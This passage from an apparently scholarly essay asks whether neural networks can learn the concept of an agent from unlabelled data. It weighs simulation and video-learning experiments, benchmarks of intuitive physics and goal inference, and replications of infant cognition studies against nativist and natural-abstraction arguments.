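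One reply is that the real world contains goal-seekers too. Foxes chased rabbits long before anyone had a concept of agents, so a simulation that includes goal-seekers copies a feature of nature, just as one that includes gravity does. If a network learned to predict falling stones in such a simulation, we wouldn't say it had inherited its concept of gravity from the programmers.

This reply is half right. A simulated world can test the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim that learners tend to find useful summaries. Rabinowitz and colleagues' network was given agents' paths but not their preferences, and it could have failed to infer one from the other. But a simulated world can't test the claim that the real world contains such summaries, because the simulation's designers have already decided that a short summary of each agent will predict what it does. Physicists who simulate gravity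 can justify what they put into the simulation with independent measurements, whereas how well a single goal summarises a fox's behaviour is part of what is in dispute.

The mazes also make the summary unusually good, because nearly all of an agent's reward usually came from one object, its preferences never changed, and it planned perfectly. Its favourite object is therefore close to an ideal natural latent. Foxes get tired, get full and lose interest, and they live among leaves and streams that move but have no goals. A network that finds goals in the mazes might not find them in a forest.

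Designers could answer part of the objection by not writing the goals themselves. They could simulate simple creatures that use up energy, copy themselves with small errors and die, in a world that also contains drifting debris. If some of the creatures came to pursue food, they would do so because of selection. The concept "agent" would then follow from the rules of the simulation without anyone having written it into them, as the value of the queen does in chess.

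### What would be stronger evidence

Recordings of the real world would be better still, provided nobody chose them for showing agents. Suppose fixed sensors tracked everything that moved through a valley, including deer, delivery robots, tumbling stones and drifting leaves. Researchers would train a network only to predict the tracks, then group its internal states without using labels. By the odds calculation given earlier, finding the concept "agent" in this network would count for far more than finding it in one trained on human text.

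Even if the network grouped the deer with the robots and the stones with the leaves, it might have learned only the category "moves by itself", a cue that attracts even newly hatched chicks. Organisations could help to distinguish this from the concept "agent". A company has no body that moves, but it may keep supplying the same customers after a port closes by switching to the next cheapest route. Shipping records would show this without describing the company as wanting anything.

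The most impressive result would be a network that learned from both the tracks and the shipments and used the same internal variable for the goals of deer, robots and companies. That variable could not represent legs or self-propelled motion, because companies have neither, and it could not represent only human purposes, because it would also apply to deer.

Researchers would need to disable the variable, as with the drivers and chess players, which should make predictions worse for all three kinds of agent but not for the stones. A network that had already learned about deer should also need fewer shipments to infer a company's goal than a network trained only on stones and leaves. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with several architectures, because a single network might have learned this variable by chance, just as each run of AlphaZero converged on one of two equally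 good replies.

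## What a failure to learn would imply

Suppose researchers train a network on the tracks from the valley, and it never groups the deer with the delivery robots. This would show only that this network, with this data, training objective and readout, did not acquire the concept "agent". It would not show that "agent" is not a natural abstraction, or that learners need innate help to find it. A success would be much more informative, because a single one proves that some learner can acquire the concept from such data.

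When a network fails to learn a concept, its training data may still be rich enough to teach that concept to another general learner. In 2021, three simple networks failed the preference task in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), which tests whether a learner expects agents to keep their goals. Two years later, Hein and Diepold's transformer passed the task after training on the same videos, with some help from labels for the agent's position.

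Without careful checks, one failure is only weak evidence that general learners can't acquire the infant's expectations from what infants see. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that they can, but bugs, short training and poor readouts still make 80% of experiments fail. If no general learner could acquire the expectations, practically all experiments would fail. One failure then multiplies the odds that the expectations are unlearnable by only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If careful checks reduced the rate of spurious failures to 20%, one failure would multiply the odds by 5, about as much as seven independent unchecked failures.

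### Finding the cause of a failure

Take a network that fails Woodward's reaching test after training on head-camera video. At least seven things could be to blame:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Data | Train the same network on more footage, or on footage with more reaching in it |
| Architecture | Train other kinds of network on the same footage |
| Training objective | Have the network predict something else, such as a frame further ahead |
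| Perception | Give the network the positions of the hand and the toys |
| Memory | Show one reach immediately before the test |
| Readout | Measure the same trained network's surprise in several ways |
| The test itself | Give the test to a program with the concept built in |

If the network passes after one of these changes, that factor was at least part of the problem. If it still fails, the factor may still matter, because the network may have a second fault. For example, a network that has seen too few examples of reaching and can't retain the first reach needs both more data and a longer memory. So researchers need to try the changes in combination before they rule any of them out.

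For BIB, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' hand-built model has already passed the last check. But that model didn't have to find the objects in an image, so its success doesn't show whether poor perception caused the networks to fail.

Poor perception could well explain a failure, even in a large model. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested leading multimodal models on 388 visual questions that need little language or knowledge. In January 2026 the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 49.7% correctly, compared with 94.1% for adults. On questions about connecting lines, adults were right 89.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 13.2%. The models often lost track of a curve where it crossed another. A model with this weakness could also lose track of which shape was the agent, and would then fail a test about goals even if it understood goals.

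### A worked example from intuitive physics

The most thorough attempt to trace such a failure concerns objects, not agents. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models that generate a continuation from a single starting frame. It used 300 pairs of nearly identical frames with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box rests just short of the point where it would tip off a table in one frame, and just past it in the other. A model gets a pair right only if both of its videos show the correct outcome, so guessing would score 25% and always giving the same answer would score 0%.

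The best model averaged 18.3%. Models did worse than guessing because they generated the same outcome twice in 72% of the real-world pairs and 89% of the simulated ones that the judges could read clearly.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models' predictions changed for the right reason. They placed an object at four equally spaced positions, with the tipping point between the second and third. A model that understands the scene should change its prediction only at the middle step. The video models changed theirs about as often at the other two steps as at the middle one. A vision-language model, which was given the same frames but answered in words, changed its answer at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others.

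To find the cause, they then took over parts of the task one at a time:

- When the prompt stated the correct outcome, the best video model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. It could mostly draw the right future, so drawing explains only part of the failure.
- A vision-language model got 87.3% of the real-world pairs right from the starting frames alone, so the frames contain the necessary information.
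- When the same model could write code to measure the image, it got 93.3% right.
- Running those measurements through a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so the physics was easy once the model had the measurements.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the video models fail mainly at reading the physical state from the frame. That is plausible, but the vision-language model's success shows only that the frame contains the information. The video models are different networks with different training, and they might encode how far the box sticks out without using it. A readout of their internal states could distinguish these explanations.

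The same design would work for agents. Imagine a shape that can go around either end of a wall to reach an object. The experimenter could move the wall to four positions, making the left route three steps shorter than the right, one step shorter, one step longer, or three steps longer. A network that expects efficient action should predict the left route for the first two positions and the right route for the last two. If a network failed, the experimenter could tell it which route the shape will take, then give it the length of each route, and see which kind of help let it succeed.

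### Competence and performance

A model tested on video generation has to produce a video, while infants only have to react to what they see. The psychologist Chaz Firestone pointed out this kind of mismatch in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that he distinguishes a system's competence, the ability it actually has, from its performance on a particular test. A machine may perform badly because of how researchers gave it the task. According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Firestone sets three conditions for a fair comparison: to limit machines the way humans are limited, to limit humans the way machines are limited, and to adapt the task to the human or machine taking it.

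The second condition is easy to forget. The models that Zhang and colleagues compared with adults, for instance, saw the two triangles only as still frames. A fairer comparison would give adults the still frames too, since they might also find it harder to tell which triangle was chasing which.

Infants are the best example of how much the measure matters. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, showed 24 nine-month-olds an animated fish that swam behind a round screen, came out on one side and went to a duck or a turtle. After eight trials with the same goal, the two animals swapped places. 19 of the 24 infants then looked longer when the fish went to the new goal than when it went to the old one. This is Woodward's result, and by this measure the infants expected the fish to keep its goal.

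The researchers also tracked where the infants looked while the fish was still behind the screen. In the first test trial, only 6 of the 24 looked to the old goal in its new place, and 9 looked to where the fish had come out before. In a second experiment with other children, eye movements did not clearly favour the goal until about age three.

Other laboratories have found the same with human hands. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tested 144 twelve-month-olds in one laboratory and 104 infants, older children and adults in another. The infants' eyes followed the familiar path whether the agent was a fish or a hand. One experiment closely copied an earlier study in which 11-month-olds had looked ahead to the goal, but did not find that effect.

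The infants pass when the measure is looking time. Judged only by their eye movements, the same infants seem to expect agents to return to the same place, which is also what the BIB network that scored 26.3% predicted. Daum and colleagues suggest that two mechanisms may be at work, one that quickly predicts where something will happen and one that evaluates an action after it is over.

A network that predicts the next frame must do so before it receives the outcome, so its prediction error is more like an infant's anticipatory eye movements than like looking time. The network may therefore face a harder test than the infants it is supposed to match. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' measure of surprise is closer to looking time, because it includes how much the model revises its estimate of the agent's preferences after observing what the agent did.

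### What pattern of failure would support nativism

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument requires that general-purpose learning be too weak to give infants their expectations. No number of failures can prove this, but many kinds of general learner failing after training on child-like data, then succeeding with a single small addition concerned with agents, would be good evidence for it.

The second half of the pattern is important because it checks most of the other possible explanations for the failure at once. If the network passes after the addition, its data, perception, memory and readout must have been adequate, at least in combination with the new part. Researchers would also need to try an equally large addition unrelated to agents, in case any extra structure would have helped.

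Even the full pattern would show only that the addition is sufficient, because some other, more general change might work just as well. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) warns against confusing sufficient mechanisms with necessary ones. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, and the paper showed that they might not be necessary.

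For objects, there is some evidence of the first half. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA, a network that predicts its own internal features for hidden parts of a video, on recordings from three children's head cameras. They then tested it on IntPhys 2, a set of paired videos in which one of each pair shows something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing. The network's prediction error should be higher for the impossible video, and guessing which one is impossible would score 50%.

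| Viewer | Training video | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, a network that fills in missing pixels | The same collection of recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours of mixed video | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Su and colleagues suggest that video alone may not be enough, and that children may also learn from how the view changes when they move. This would count against learning from video alone, but not against empiricism, because an infant's own movements are also experience. They also point out that 472 hours is far less than children see.

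The last network in the table saw more than 3,000 times as much video as the first and did hardly any better, which makes it doubtful that these results are the first half of the pattern, as a nativist could claim. When a network fails with almost any amount and kind of data, the cause is more likely to be something the experiments share, such as the type of network or the way of measuring surprise. V-JEPA networks have passed simpler tests of intuitive physics, so the moving cameras and shadows in the new test may also make its videos harder for them to process.

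Researchers usually average a network's prediction error over the whole picture, which can hide a brief error in one small region. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* also measured the error only where and when the impossible event became visible. For an early version of a V-JEPA network trained on children's head-camera video, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, but the number correct hardly changed, from 66 with the usual measure to 71 with the local one. So a better readout can change which pairs a network gets right without improving its overall score much.

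A general change to the learner may help more. After training on 868 hours of head-camera video, Aw and colleagues' Zero-shot World Model predicted what a hand would do to objects, while V-JEPA2 mostly failed after training on the same footage. The networks differed mainly in what they had to predict and how the researchers queried them, and neither difference was specific to a kind of object. This is some evidence against the nativist interpretation, although the physical tests differed from those in IntPhys 2.

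For agents, the evidence is further from the full pattern. Small networks have failed several tests, but they were trained on cartoons rather than on what a child sees. Treger and Ullman's animacy label was a small addition that helped a lot, but it was tested on sequences of icons in which the label determined the answer. Nobody seems to have trained the same learners on child-like video with and without such an addition. A detector for things that start moving by themselves would be worth trying, since chicks with no visual experience prefer such things. A detector for things that change colour could serve as the control.

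### What failure would mean for natural abstractions

Whether a failure counts against "agent" as a natural abstraction depends on how well the network predicts agents without the concept. There are three cases to distinguish:

- The network predicts agents badly and lacks the concept. This is little evidence either way, because the hypothesis says that successful learners converge, and this one has not succeeded.
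- The network predicts agents well and has the concept. This supports the hypothesis, to the extent that the concept did not come from people.
- The network predicts agents well using quite different internal concepts. This would be the strongest evidence against the hypothesis.

Most of the failures on animated benchmarks belong to the first case. The third case would require a network that handled new walls, new goals and new kinds of creature as well as we do but divided up the world differently, for example by using separate, unrelated methods to predict deer, drivers and companies.

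It would be difficult to show that a network was of this kind, partly because its good performance might be an illusion. In the V-JEPA experiment above, the usual measure counted 19 of the 150 pairs as correct even though the network's error at the impossible event itself gave the wrong answer. If researchers looked for the concept of a solid object in such a network and didn't find it, they might think they had found an alien physics when the network had only scored well by luck.

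The distinction between competence and performance also applies inside the network. When a probe fails to find the concept "agent", the network may lack it, or the probe may be too simple to detect it. The grandmaster-level chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied perhaps comes closest to the third case, since human concepts became harder to detect in its deeper layers. But its early layers encoded many of them well, and the deeper layers may have held the same information in a form the probes missed.

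Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes it even harder to draw conclusions from a probe that finds nothing. If an agent's preference is a natural latent, then any latent that fully accounts for the dependence between the agent's choices must determine that preference. A network that uses such a latent to predict those choices as well as possible therefore contains the information about the preference somewhere. The network could use the preference as a single unit, or it could work from many smaller facts from which an observer could reconstruct the preference with effort.

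So evidence for the third case would have to be positive. Researchers would need to identify the network's own concepts, show that its predictions depend on them, and find situations where those concepts and ours lead to different expectations. Suppose a network used a single variable, "things about to harm me", for both predators and falling rocks. Disabling that variable should make its predictions about both worse but leave its predictions about harmless deer intact, although we would call a deer an agent and a rock not. Another case study by Funke and colleagues shows that human bias can affect how such comparisons are interpreted. Researchers who expect to find agents will tend to label the first variable that responds to deer "agent" and stop looking.

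### How firm the infant findings are

A network can fall short of infants only if infants really have the expectation in question. For some well-known findings, this is now doubtful.

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) describes an attempt by 37 laboratories to replicate this result. They tested 1,018 infants between about five and ten months old and could use data from 567. In the version with a climber, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would predict. The preference may be weaker than the first study suggested, may appear later, or may not exist.

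The evidence that two-year-olds anticipate actions based on false beliefs has not replicated well either. The original experiment, also from 2007, based its conclusion on 20 children. They saw a woman watch a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. The puppet took the ball away while her back was turned, and most of the children then looked towards the window she would reach through if she believed the ball was still in the box. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, did not replicate the result in 48 two- to three-year-olds or in another 78 children aged 25 months, but did in 115 adults.

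Two of the original researchers then took part in a larger attempt. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original videos. Of the 90 who paid enough attention, only 49 looked to the correct side in a practice trial where the woman knew where the ball was. In the false-belief test, 22 of those 49 looked to the correct side, about as many as would by chance. Since nearly half of the attentive children had failed the practice trial, Kampis and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably get children to predict actions. They say that their results don't show whether infants understand beliefs.

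A much larger collaboration, ManyBabies 2, began with the simpler difference between knowing and not knowing. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, who watched one animated character chase another that had hidden. Adults looked ahead to the hiding place when the chaser knew where it was, but not when the chaser didn't. Toddlers looked ahead to it in both cases, and more when the chaser didn't know.

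Lucie Zimmer, who worked on the study, thinks the animations may be partly responsible. The chaser moved back and forth more in one condition, and a bear that stayed visible in the other may have confused the children. Zimmer thinks it would not make sense to run the planned false-belief study in children until researchers have dealt with such problems.

The two agent expectations are better supported, at least by looking-time measures. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* repeated a test of whether infants expect agents to act efficiently. Infants tested in the laboratory looked for an average of 16.3 seconds at a familiar but inefficient jump and 11.4 seconds at a new but efficient one. Infants tested online showed a similar difference, at 19.7 and 14.1 seconds. Several looking-time studies, including the one with the fish, have also found that infants expect agents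 to keep their goals, although in BIB the effect was only just significant.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, tests helping and false belief as well as goals. Their transformer's poor results on the helping and false-belief tests fall short by adult standards, but we don't know that infants would do better. The toddlers in ManyBabies 2 took a somewhat different test, but their responses, like the transformer's, followed the hidden object's actual location regardless of what the agent had seen.
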